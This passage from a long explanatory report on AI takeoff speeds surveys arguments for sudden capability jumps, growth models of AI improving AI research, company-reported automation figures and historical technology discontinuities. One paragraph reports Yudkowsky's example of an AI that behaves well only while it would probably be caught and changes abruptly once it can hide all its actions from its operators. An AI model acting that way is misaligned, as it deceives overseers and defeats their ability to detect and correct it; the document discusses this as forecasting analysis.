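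Christiano also put a limit on how much the example should change anyone's mind. Someone might start with a 10 percent belief that intelligence is unusually prone to jumps. They might also think that, even if it isn't, a leap like the one from apes to people had a 50 percent chance of happening, because evolution wasn't aiming at usefulness. Learning that the leap happened can then at most double their odds, from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises their belief to about 18 percent. If they had given Christiano's explanation only a 5 percent chance, the odds could rise twentyfold and their belief could reach 69 percent. Yudkowsky objected that explanations constructed to excuse a few awkward facts often deserve low probabilities.

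More research could strengthen the argument. AI Impacts wants to know which mental abilities are far stronger in individual people than in apes, whether evolution was indirectly selecting for those abilities, and how much of human success they explain.

### When steady progress becomes useful

AI might suddenly cross a threshold at which it can do AI research or run a business, even if its underlying abilities grow steadily. Similarly, boats might gain a few miles of range every year, but a boat that can sail 90 percent of the way to the next island is no use for reaching it. People could suddenly settle the island in the year that boats become able to sail the whole way.

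*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) quotes a 1959 guess by the mathematician I. J. Good that a mechanical brain would not be really useful until it was near some critical size. He expected only a short time to pass between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. This now looks wrong as a general claim, because AI has become useful in many jobs long before matching people at everything. Particular abilities could still have thresholds.

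AI Impacts replies with an economic argument that progress should usually be smoother in the things people pay for than in technical measures. Suppose today's guns fire bullets at 100 metres a second, and a gun that fires them at just over 500 is a hundred times as useful as one just below that speed. Manufacturers will pay almost a hundred times the usual cost to pass 500. Buyers then get a much better gun at a much higher price, so speed jumps but value for money hardly changes.

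The reply assumes that manufacturers know where the threshold is and can reach it early by spending more. Rice addresses the first assumption, arguing that if nobody knows AI research will suddenly benefit at a certain level of ability, nobody will pay extra to reach it, and the first company to do so may get a large and unexpected advantage. AI companies know that a system able to do all of a researcher's work would be valuable, but they may not know which improvement will make that possible.

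Yudkowsky suggested a threshold where more spending would not make the change gradual. An AI that could hide only 95 percent of its actions from its operators would have a reason to behave well, because they would probably catch it, but an AI that could hide everything would not. Its behaviour could therefore change suddenly even if its ability to hide had improved gradually, and operators would not see a series of slightly larger offences first. He also compared AI that improves itself to a nuclear reactor. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the number of neutrons falls to about a 22,000th of its original size after 10,000 generations, while at 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold.

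Competition with people might create another threshold, because demand for an AI could rise sharply once it goes from slightly worse than a human worker to slightly better. AI Impacts replies that people's abilities vary widely and that AI will overtake them at different times on different tasks, so there is no single moment at which it becomes competitive. AI Impacts would reconsider if people turned out to vary very little in some mental skill that matters for almost every task.

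### Uneven skills

A self-driving car has to handle many tasks, such as noticing cyclists, reading road signs and predicting what pedestrians will do. It can't replace a driver until it is good enough at the hardest of these tasks, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing cyclists. If cities replaced human drivers at that point, cycling might suddenly become much safer. In the same way, the first AI to match people at their strongest skills would already exceed them at many others.

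Suppose that a job needs four skills and that a good human worker scores 100 on each. An AI scores 400, 300, 150 and 70. It can't be left to work alone because its fourth score is too low. When that score reaches 100, the AI can take over the whole job, and it will be four times as good as a person at one of the skills and three times as good at another.

AI Impacts points out that people can usually use a machine's strengths before it replaces them. Drivers already navigate by computer, so self-driving cars won't cause a leap in navigation. The same is partly true of language models, since workers can already draw on their wide knowledge. But people can't use every strength this way. A human driver can't use the fast reactions of a computer that drives unsafely, and an AI that thinks a hundred times faster than its supervisor still has to wait for the supervisor's decisions. The argument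 for a sudden jump is strongest for abilities like these. AI Impacts adds that similar jumps should occur whenever one kind of process replaces another, but it has found few. It may have missed some, because such jumps can look like new products with no earlier trend.

A related argument is that a new technology can score high on some measure from the start. The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build an albatross-sized one first. The first full AGI might likewise begin with some important ability that no earlier system had. AI Impacts answers that if the ability were important, it would also affect something people already measured, such as how well a company turns resources into profit. AI Impacts is open to historical counterexamples but does not know of any.

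### How many breakthroughs remain

If AI needs several more discoveries to reach human level, the size of the last one depends on how many there are. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* assumes for simplicity that they are all about equally large. Suppose human level is 100 on some scale and AI is at 40. If two discoveries remain, the last takes AI from 70 to 100, which would be a large jump. If twenty remain, the last takes it from 97 to 100, which might look like ordinary progress.

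The model first asks whether there is a missing gear. If there is, the number of remaining breakthroughs doesn't matter. Otherwise, the model uses three ranges, which the post offers as a provisional plan:

| Range | New paradigms needed | Breakthroughs needed | Size of the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0–2 | 0–9 | Large |
| Intermediate | 3–9 | 10–100 | Small |
| Huge number | More than 10 | More than 100 | Very small |

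The middle range is based on the history of AI. The post tentatively counts three paradigms so far: hand-written knowledge, deep search and deep learning. It supposes there have been perhaps ten times as many smaller breakthroughs, such as the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. An intermediate number of further paradigms or breakthroughs would be about as many as there have been so far, or somewhat more.

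The post has no settled definition of a breakthrough. The computer scientist Stuart Russell named four that he thought were still needed: understanding language or common sense, cumulative learning, discovering hierarchy, and managing one's own thinking. Four would count as "few", but according to the post, each might turn out to be a series of smaller breakthroughs. The number also depends on the approach, and deep learning with ordinary improvements would probably need fewer breakthroughs than whole brain emulation.

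The assumption that the discoveries are equal in size is a strong one. If there were twenty discoveries and the last provided half of the remaining gain, AI would jump from 70 to 100, just as it would with only two. Yudkowsky similarly told Christiano that an AI with 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95 percent of the final system's intelligence.

Yudkowsky has guessed that superintelligence is between zero and two breakthroughs the size of the transformer away. One forum writer argued that the difference between zero and one was enormous. If no breakthroughs are needed, developers will reach superintelligence by scaling up and improving current methods. That could happen within months, but capability would rise through a series of models, and governments could monitor the huge industrial effort needed to build them. If an insight is missing, somebody will eventually think of it and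 try it. The first system to use it might inherit encyclopaedic knowledge of the world, a very large working memory and superhuman speed from language models, so even a crude version might be more capable than any person.

This is the uneven-skills argument applied to language models, and it conflicts with the table. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* includes zero remaining breakthroughs in the range that makes a large last step likely, but if none remain, there is no last breakthrough that could be large. The forum writer's approach seems better because it treats zero as a separate case, in which any jump would have to come from something else, such as hardware.

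Another participant expected even a breakthrough to arrive gradually, because researchers usually find a poor version first and then improve it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were arguably the largest public advance of the preceding year and a half. OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023, long before it released o1, its first such model. Similarly, the 2017 paper on the transformer showed that a language model could do without an older component, but the transformer's central mechanism already existed. This participant saw perhaps a 10 percent chance that an algorithmic breakthrough would lead from much weaker systems to very powerful AI within about a month. They gave perhaps a 40 percent chance to a milder case, in which a method less than a year old had made progress substantially faster for a time.

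A third participant doubted that anyone could know in advance whether the last step would be a breakthrough or an incremental gain. Spending on computing can't keep growing at its recent rate, so incremental progress should slow after about 2030 if AI has not yet automated its own development. If AI reaches that point later, the advance is more likely to depend on a new idea.

### Byrnes's case for a brain-like AI

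The most detailed recent argument for a sudden jump is *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), in which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that intelligence has a simple core and needs very little hardware. He predicted that a small group would develop a new kind of AI, based on principles like those of the human brain, and that it would go from unimpressive to superintelligent in two years or less. He didn't think it would have to improve itself to do this.

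Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning system of about 100 million repeating units. Nobody knows how it works, but humans invented farming, science and rockets with the same basic brain. Byrnes concludes that at least one extremely powerful learning method exists that researchers have not found. He also believes language models will never reach superintelligence, however much their developers add to them, but he doesn't argue for this in the essay.

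The jump would be sudden because the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models become useful early because they get most of their power from imitating human writing, whereas a brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself. Early versions of a brain-like AI would do nothing that language models couldn't do better, and few people would pay attention to them. Byrnes thinks that by the time a version did something impressive, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. They might need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. By his account, the equivalent research in the scenario *AI 2027* takes millions of person-years.

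Byrnes also guesses that someone could train a human-level system of this kind on roughly one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing used to train large language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10²². A commenter estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations cost about $200,000 in 2025. At that price, the training run would cost around $13,000. If so, tens of thousands of people and organisations could build superintelligence once they knew how, and monitoring large data centres would do little to stop them.

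One objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with great profit potential, but he gives four examples of things people could arguably have invented much earlier: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 (which has its thickest part nearer the hands), and nuclear chain reactions. He admits that chain reactions had to wait for advances in physics, then asks why AI could not be waiting for a similar advance. He adds that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, despite a million-dollar prize, and that a proof might still look simple once someone found it.

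These examples show that people can overlook a good idea for a long time, but most of them don't show that finding such an idea brings an enormous gain. A suitcase with wheels is only somewhat better than one without. Chain reactions are the best example for Byrnes because they led to a huge leap in explosive power, but they are also the example he is least sure people could have discovered earlier.

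### Objections and replies

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that weaker versions of the new AI would come first and would run on much larger computers. At the commenter's prices, training an early version that needs a thousand times as much computing as a human lifetime would cost about $200 million, which the largest AI companies could afford. The commenter expected such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. But someone would first have to spend $200 million on a method that had not yet done anything impressive. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2021, saying that a slightly worse AI might not persuade any company's board to invest.

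The same commenter thought that developers would smooth the transition by combining brain-like methods with imitation. Byrnes doubted this, giving the example of Alice, who hears Bob say something she doesn't understand and asks what he means. He thought a module that made her repeat Bob's words would probably hinder her learning. The commenter replied that the important question was whether developers could find some use for the data, even if human brains couldn't. The answer also affects how much a late insight would gain from language models. A new system that builds on them can inherit their knowledge, but developers will probably also see useful partial results along the way. There may be less warning if the system learns from scratch, but it must then first acquire knowledge that language models already have.

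A second objection was based on evolution. Natural selection makes small changes and keeps those that help, so it probably built the brain from many parts that were each useful when added. If there are twenty such parts, researchers might get modest AI from a few of them and then need years to find the rest. Byrnes answered that an AI with only some of the parts would do nothing existing systems couldn't. Another commenter pointed out that researchers might not find the parts in the order evolution did. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that worked, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece might not have a working engine until the last piece was in place.

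Others questioned how simple the core is. One said a 30-page guide could explain most of what makes language models work, though working that out took years of research. Another cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning researchers have already discovered many of the cortex's secrets. A later commenter doubted the hardware estimate. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take thousands of times the memory of a gaming card. Byrnes's estimate can be right only if an efficient program needs to store far less than that.

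Go gives some idea of how wide the human range is. Byrnes compared his new AI to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games and needed little extra work to go from skilled to superhuman. According to the long comment, going from a skilled player to well beyond the best one would take an estimated 30 to 300 times as much computing. If developers increased their effective computing power tenfold every year, that would take one and a half to two and a half years. For AI in general, the commenter expected slower gains near the level of the best humans, at a rate that would require about 40,000 times as much computing to cross the same range, or more than four and a half years. A developer with large data centres ready could go faster, at least for the first part of the increase.

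In 2026, after studying how language models had become more efficient, Byrnes wrote that he stood by the essay. In an interview early that year, he said he no longer predicted that language models would "plateau", since they might keep improving in some respects, as chess programs do at chess. But he thought they had permanent weaknesses, especially in areas new to humanity. He acknowledged that he would probably have been surprised by how much they could now do, and that he was no expert on their recent progress.

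Byrnes and people who expect language models to reach AGI now disagree about a fairly specific question, which is whether models can keep improving by training on what earlier models learned. In an online exchange, someone suggested that a million copies of a future model could each gather a week's experience, which developers could use to train the next model. Byrnes expected the models to make mistakes, learn those mistakes as facts and eventually get worse. Another participant replied that this need not happen if the models checked their conclusions with experiments and human reviewers before learning from them. If models trained this way keep adding to human knowledge over many generations, Byrnes's main premise is wrong. If they get worse despite the checks, it becomes more likely that an insight is missing, though that insight could still arrive in stages.

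## Growth models of AI improving AI

AI progress could also become extremely fast through an intelligence explosion made up of ordinary improvements, without anyone discovering a missing insight. Researchers have used an equation from the economics of innovation to work out when the feedback from better AI to AI research would make progress accelerate.

### When feedback accelerates

Apart from a constant that sets the units, the equation is:

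growth rate of *A* = *A*⁻ᵇ × *E*ˡ

Here *A* is the level of the software, such as the number of AI workers of a given quality that a fixed set of computers can run, and *E* is research effort. The exponent *b* measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If *b* is 1, doubling the level of the software halves its growth rate for the same research effort. The exponent *l* measures how much extra effort helps. If *l* is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If researchers repeat work or have to wait for one another, *l* is below 1 and the gain is smaller.

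While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it, every doubling of *A* doubles the number of AI researchers the same computers can run, so *E* rises in proportion to *A* and the growth rate becomes *A* to the power *l* − *b*. Growth accelerates if *l* is greater than *b*, slows if it is smaller, and stays constant if the two are equal.

Suppose that *b* is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. If *l* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last, so the tenth takes less than two months, and infinitely many doublings would take just under four years in total. If *l* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last, and the tenth takes 21 months. Only the difference between *l* and *b* matters here, so an *l* of 0.6 and a *b* of 0.4 give the same doubling times as 1.2 and 1. The lower values don't require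 twice as many researchers to more than double the rate of progress, which few people would expect.

Handing all AI research to AI is therefore not enough to cause an explosion. If ideas become harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, progress slows even without a human bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this result with I. J. Good's 1965 claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines.

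The doublings also cannot continue forever, because a fixed amount of hardware can do only so much, however good the software is. Suppose the limit is a thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings. These take just under three years if *l* is 1.2 and ten years if *l* is 0.8. If the limit is only an eightfold improvement, they take 16 months and 21 months respectively, so it hardly matters whether growth was accelerating. In practice, growth would probably slow well before the limit, as the remaining improvements became scarce. The distance to the limit therefore matters as much as the exponents, and nobody has a good way to measure it.

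### Davidson's 2023 model

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made an early attempt to turn this reasoning into dates. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), he asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they made this a priority. Davidson calls AI that can do all these tasks AGI, but many narrow systems working together would qualify, so the end point is closer to HLMI than to full AGI.

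The model measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Davidson guessed that AI able to do all the tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute in training as AI able to do 20 percent of them, though he considered anything from ten to 100 million times plausible. The model simulates how quickly developers would achieve that increase through better algorithms, cheaper chips and higher spending.

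| Version of the calculation | Years from 20 to 100 percent |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate with human investment only | 8 |
| Full model with human investment only | 12 |
| Full model with AI also doing research and other work | 5 |
| Median of many simulations with varied inputs | 3 |

Help from AI shortens the takeoff from twelve years to five, more than any other change in the table. In the simulations, takeoff had a 10 percent chance of taking less than 0.8 years and a 10 percent chance of taking more than 12.5. Davidson also expected superintelligence less than a year after AGI, mainly because AGI would multiply software research effort more than tenfold.

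The distance is one of the most important inputs. In the simple estimate, effective compute grows about tenfold every two years, so the plausible distances correspond to takeoffs of two to sixteen years. The difficulty of AGI also matters. If AGI needs little more computing than today's largest training runs, the distance must be short. In that case, developers will also be using only a small share of the world's chips for their largest runs when takeoff begins, so they can cover much of the distance by using a larger share.

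Epoch AI programmed the model and put it online as *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, so anyone can change the settings. Astral Codex Ten found it fairly hard to choose settings that prevented an explosion. Two assumptions that did so were that adding more researchers at the same time helps very little, and that the tasks AI can't do hold up everything else. Both required values that seemed inconsistent with evidence from the ordinary economy. However, the model's "conservative" settings also prevented the explosion, even with those two inputs reset to their usual values, so several less extreme changes can together have the same effect.

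Davidson's model treats bottlenecks as less severe than Amdahl's law does. Under Amdahl's law, a job can reach at most ten times its old speed when AI does 90 percent of it instantly. Davidson's formula lets an abundance of one kind of work partly make up for a shortage of another. In its simplest version, with the parameter value Davidson chose, unlimited AI labour on 90 percent of the tasks could speed up the work by up to 100 times. Someone who thinks AI research follows Amdahl's law should expect less acceleration than Davidson did before the last tasks are automated, and a steeper rise when they are.

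The dates in Davidson's model are now outdated. He had investors recognizing AI's importance around 2034, which Astral Codex Ten in 2023 already thought far too late, and the median date for AGI was 2043. Later models kept the general approach but changed the components. They include the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, whose later date for automated coding came partly from assuming weaker early feedback.

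### Software, chips and factories

Davidson's model combines several feedback loops that can run at different speeds. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) separates them. In a software explosion, AI improves only algorithms and other software. In an AI-technology explosion, it also designs better chips, and in a full-stack explosion, it also produces them.

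Software can improve fastest because it requires no physical construction, and one company could run the whole loop on chips it already owns. The other two loops, chip technology and chip production, might start more gradually but could also become very fast, even if software improvement stalled. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country. They expect a full-stack explosion, which involves all three loops, to spread power across many, since chip production depends on many industries.

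In a further, financial loop, better AI brings in more revenue or investment, which companies spend on more chips for training and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues note that this already happens at individual companies, long before AI has much effect on the whole economy. This loop is also the easiest for outsiders to interrupt. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

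### Could software be enough?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examined the software loop alone, assuming that hardware stops growing once AI can do all AI research. The chips that trained the first such AI could then run a workforce equivalent to perhaps millions of top researchers. Forethought guessed that this might cut the time software takes to double in efficiency from about six months to a month or two. Whether progress then accelerated further would depend on how quickly improvements became harder to find.

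In a simple example, AI researchers write papers, and each batch of papers doubles the number of researchers that the hardware can run. The example starts with one AI, each AI writes one paper a month, and the first doubling takes two papers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, they last three months and then four and a half, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second lasts six weeks, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

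To see which case is more realistic, Forethought estimated the return to research, meaning the number of times software doubles when total past research doubles. This is roughly *l* divided by *b*, so progress accelerates if the return is above 1. The estimates below come from periods when humans did the research.

| Field | Estimated return to research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
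| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles of a standard form | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Of these estimates, Forethought gave the most weight to the one for image recognition, but it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so even there the data don't show whether the return is above or below 1. The estimate for algorithms in general is the weakest because it uses the number of programmers and computer science graduates as a proxy for research effort. Forethought then raised its overall estimate to between 1 and 4 because the measurements leave out most new abilities and the gains from methods applied after training.

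Even a return below 1 could bring a year of rapid progress. If the first doubling takes a month and the return is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year. If the return is 3 instead, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three months if there were no physical limit.

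### Experiments need computing power

The historical estimates have a serious weakness because computers were also getting faster while researchers were improving AI software, and the researchers used those computers for experiments. In 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. Some of the progress that Forethought attributed to researchers may therefore have come from hardware, and that progress would stop if the hardware stopped growing.

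Forethought offers several replies. More efficient software lets the same hardware run more experiments. AI researchers could also design experiments better, catch mistakes beforehand and stop each test once its result is clear. They could learn from small tests, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. Or they could focus on methods that need few large experiments, such as better prompts and tools for existing models.

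These replies work well if a small, efficient experiment can answer the same question as a large one. But some algorithms may show their value only at a large physical scale. Gundlach and others (2025), as discussed by Cunningham and colleagues, found that training algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Researchers may have been picking the easiest improvements at each new scale, and if hardware were fixed, they would have no new scale to move to.

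Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which AI's ability equals computing power multiplied by algorithmic quality, but quality above the level of computing power has no effect. If computing power is 100, raising algorithmic quality from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing without more computing power. They also suggest a less discouraging explanation for the pattern, which is that researchers may have looked for methods that suit large computers because they expected to get larger computers. Researchers might find different methods if they knew the hardware would stay the same.

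Forethought lowered its estimate of the return to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. It still considered a software explosion "at least decently likely", but a range centred near 1 is weak evidence for or against one. Whitfill and Wu later tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing for experiments, but their results were inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Companies could learn more by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and computing and comparing their results, though this would be expensive.

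Training a new model also often takes months, which is too long for a fast loop. Forethought answers that developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the training. After a thirtyfold gain, they could train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. If they started with a two-month run and did this every time, all the later runs together would take another month. But every round would need a further thirtyfold gain, or almost five doublings, so this works only if the software is already improving very quickly.

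### How strong the feedback was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues examined whether current feedback is strong enough for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without growth in human labour, hardware or other outside inputs. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been tripling every year, which gives a return to research of 1. In Epoch AI's data, a model gains about one ECI point when effective compute rises by roughly 15 percent.

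To keep progress from slowing, a model one point better must therefore make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. If it makes research only 5 percent more productive, the workforce grows more slowly than the difficulty of the work, and the next point takes longer than the last.

The actual productivity gain per point appears to be lower than the 15 percent threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At 15 percent per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

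But the result depends heavily on rough inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineering is only part of research. If the true gain were twofold, each point would be worth about 4 percent. However, they also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort had still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and a gain of 9 percent would be enough.

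The average may also hide a recent change. If AI added nothing to productivity over the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight, each recent point would be worth about 19 percent, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the value of a point has been rising, so their result doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

METR, an AI evaluation organisation where two of the paper's authors work, describes the calculation as "very loose" in a research note and says the evidence for the various bottlenecks isn't overwhelming (METR, 2026). It could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 15 percent threshold is most useful as a guide to what to measure, since a company could compare how much research its staff get done with each successive model.

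An acceleration could also begin and then fade. AI may be much better at some parts of AI development, such as making programs run faster on existing chips, than at others. If a program runs a chip at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency, a perfect program could only double the speed. Progress would speed up while AI made the easy gains, then slow down when the other parts became the bottleneck.

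Progress could also be narrow. AI might improve rapidly at mathematics, programming and other tasks with easily checked answers, but slowly at judgement or learning in unfamiliar situations. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, ability at easily checked tasks can sustain the feedback loop without accelerating economic output. Christiano's output test might not detect such a takeoff until much later, when the gains spread to other work.

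The speed of progress doesn't necessarily show whether AI self-improvement can sustain its own growth. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) combines the strength of feedback and the rate at which research gets harder into a number similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. When this number is above 1, each improvement leads to enough further improvement to keep the process growing. AI could cross that level before anyone noticed an acceleration, just as an epidemic can start growing while there are few cases. Progress can also be rapid below that level if companies keep adding people and computers.

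### What the companies report

Most of the evidence about AI's contribution to AI research comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which choose what to measure and publish. All figures below are self-reported.

| Company | Measure | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of its code written by Claude | Under 5 percent before the preview of Claude Code; 80 percent in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day | About eight times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
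| Anthropic | Research decisions on which Claude did better than human researchers | 50 percent for models released in 2025; 64 percent in April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing used to run AI for internal coding | 100 times as large in July 2026 as six months earlier |
| OpenAI | Daily spending on coding agents by the median researcher | Near $0 in February 2026; about $600 in late August |

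The share of code comes from *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on the sudden popularity of the term "recursive self-improvement". The agent spending comes from a chart that the programmer Willison (2026) described on his blog. Cunningham and colleagues report the other three.

All five measures rose, some very steeply, so AI almost certainly does much more of the companies' research work than it did in 2024. But these increases don't show that research is progressing several times faster. An engineer who merges eight times as much code may be merging longer programs, or trying more ideas that fail. Spending measures research inputs, not results. Willison guessed that the sharp rise in late July came when OpenAI's staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the rise may reflect enthusiasm for a new tool. The 100-fold increase started from an unknown share, which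 may have been tiny.

The comparison of research decisions is more relevant, because choosing what to try next could remain a bottleneck after AI has taken over the coding. But a researcher's decisions affect one another, so being right slightly more often on separate questions doesn't show that Claude could direct a project for months.

A more direct test would be whether algorithms are improving faster than before. Outsiders can't easily check this because companies have published little since 2024 about the computing power used to train their models. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of a new model's gain came from better algorithms and how much from a larger training run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical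 advances AI produces.

### What smooth models leave out

None of these models can rule out a jump. Davidson assumed that AI improves continuously as research effort increases and that developers will reach AGI just by scaling and refining current methods. Astral Codex Ten commented that Davidson's report had mostly assumed away the concerns of Yudkowsky and his colleagues. Forethought likewise considered only ordinary improvements, to see whether they would be enough.

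The data have the same limitation. An estimate of the return to research from ten years of steady progress averages over the discoveries researchers made in those years, so it contains no information about a different kind of AI that nobody has built. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like AI would need very little hardware, the equation could describe progress in language models accurately until the new system overtook them.

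The equation is more useful for predicting what would follow a jump. Suppose that AI already does all the research, that *b* is 1, and that a discovery suddenly makes the software 100 times better. If *l* is 1.2, progress is then about 2.5 times as fast as before the discovery and keeps accelerating, which could lead to an explosion. If *l* is 0.8, progress falls to 40 percent of its old rate because the remaining improvements are much harder to find, and a long slowdown could follow.

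## Sudden jumps in the history of technology

Growth models can't show how likely a sudden jump in AI is, so some forecasters have looked at how often other technologies have jumped. AI Impacts did the most detailed study, mostly between 2015 and 2020. Its researchers gathered around ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped, then looked for measures with enough historical data. They ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, from building heights to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

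| | At least 10 years of progress | At least 100 years | At least 100 years, and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

One event can cause jumps in several trends, so there are fewer events than jumps. Robust jumps are those that clearly broke with the earlier trend. The ten events in the last column include the Pyramid of Djoser, the Great Eastern, nuclear weapons and the George Washington Bridge.

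### Three of the ten cases

In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. They took about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner. By AI Impacts' measure, the speed at which a military load could cross the ocean jumped by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. But aircraft had not suddenly improved. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the best liners in 1909, so it would have been only six years ahead of the trend if it had been able to cross the Atlantic. Aircraft became faster over the next 16 years, but none could fly the 1,600 miles or so across the ocean until 1919, so the first crossing added all that improvement to the record at once.

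The first intercontinental missile, tested in 1957, caused a jump of about 500 years in the same record. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one was bound to be far faster than any aeroplane. Grace points out that someone who had plotted the speed of rockets as well as aeroplanes could have predicted the jump.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, reduced the time needed to send a 140-character message across the Atlantic by an amount equal to 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. Ships took over a week. But the cable needed 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words, and delivery times for long letters would have shown no jump. The cable also failed after about a month.

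Some jumps were the start of a faster trend. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 kelvin a year until a new ceramic broke the record in 1987, and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace found 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She considers this a quick observation that needs checking. The Egyptian pyramids are among the clear exceptions, since nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years after them.

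### From a count to a base rate

A base rate is how often something happens in a group of similar cases. A forecaster can use it before considering what is special about the case being forecast. The same 38 trends give several quite different base rates for AI.

Twelve of the trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust jump. But some trends cover thousands of years, whereas AI may reach human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within a few decades. On average, a trend had one such jump per thousand years, which implies about a 2 percent chance of one in the next twenty years. This estimate is probably too low, because very little happened in most of those years.

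HLMI is a level that AI has to pass, so the most relevant figure is the share of progress that came from jumps. Large, robust jumps made up only 1.4 percent of new data points but 14 percent of all progress in the average trend, because a large jump covers more levels than an ordinary step. If a score rises from 0 to 20 in nine steps of one point and one of eleven, only one step in ten is a jump, but a level chosen at random has a 55 percent chance of falling within it. Grace wrote that the study had made her think large jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not very common.

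This figure is probably too high, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts describes its results as a "loose upper bound" for similar technologies. The cases also overlap, with four of the ten events coming from three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic.

The choice of metric matters even more. Of the 88 jumps, 73 were in the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. Six other trends tracked something close to the product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could gin in a day, and had only two jumps in total, neither large. One explanation is that engineers can greatly improve one feature by sacrificing others. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, a jump of 227 years' progress in altitude, but its shells were small, its barrel wore out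 quickly and it was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. HLMI depends on how much useful work machines can do, which is harder to increase by such a sacrifice. However, six trends are too few to prove much.

Gaps in the data can also create apparent jumps. Two cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of their time, perhaps only because nobody recorded the gins that came before them. The robustness test is meant to remove cases like this, but it depends on personal judgement and may remove some real jumps too.

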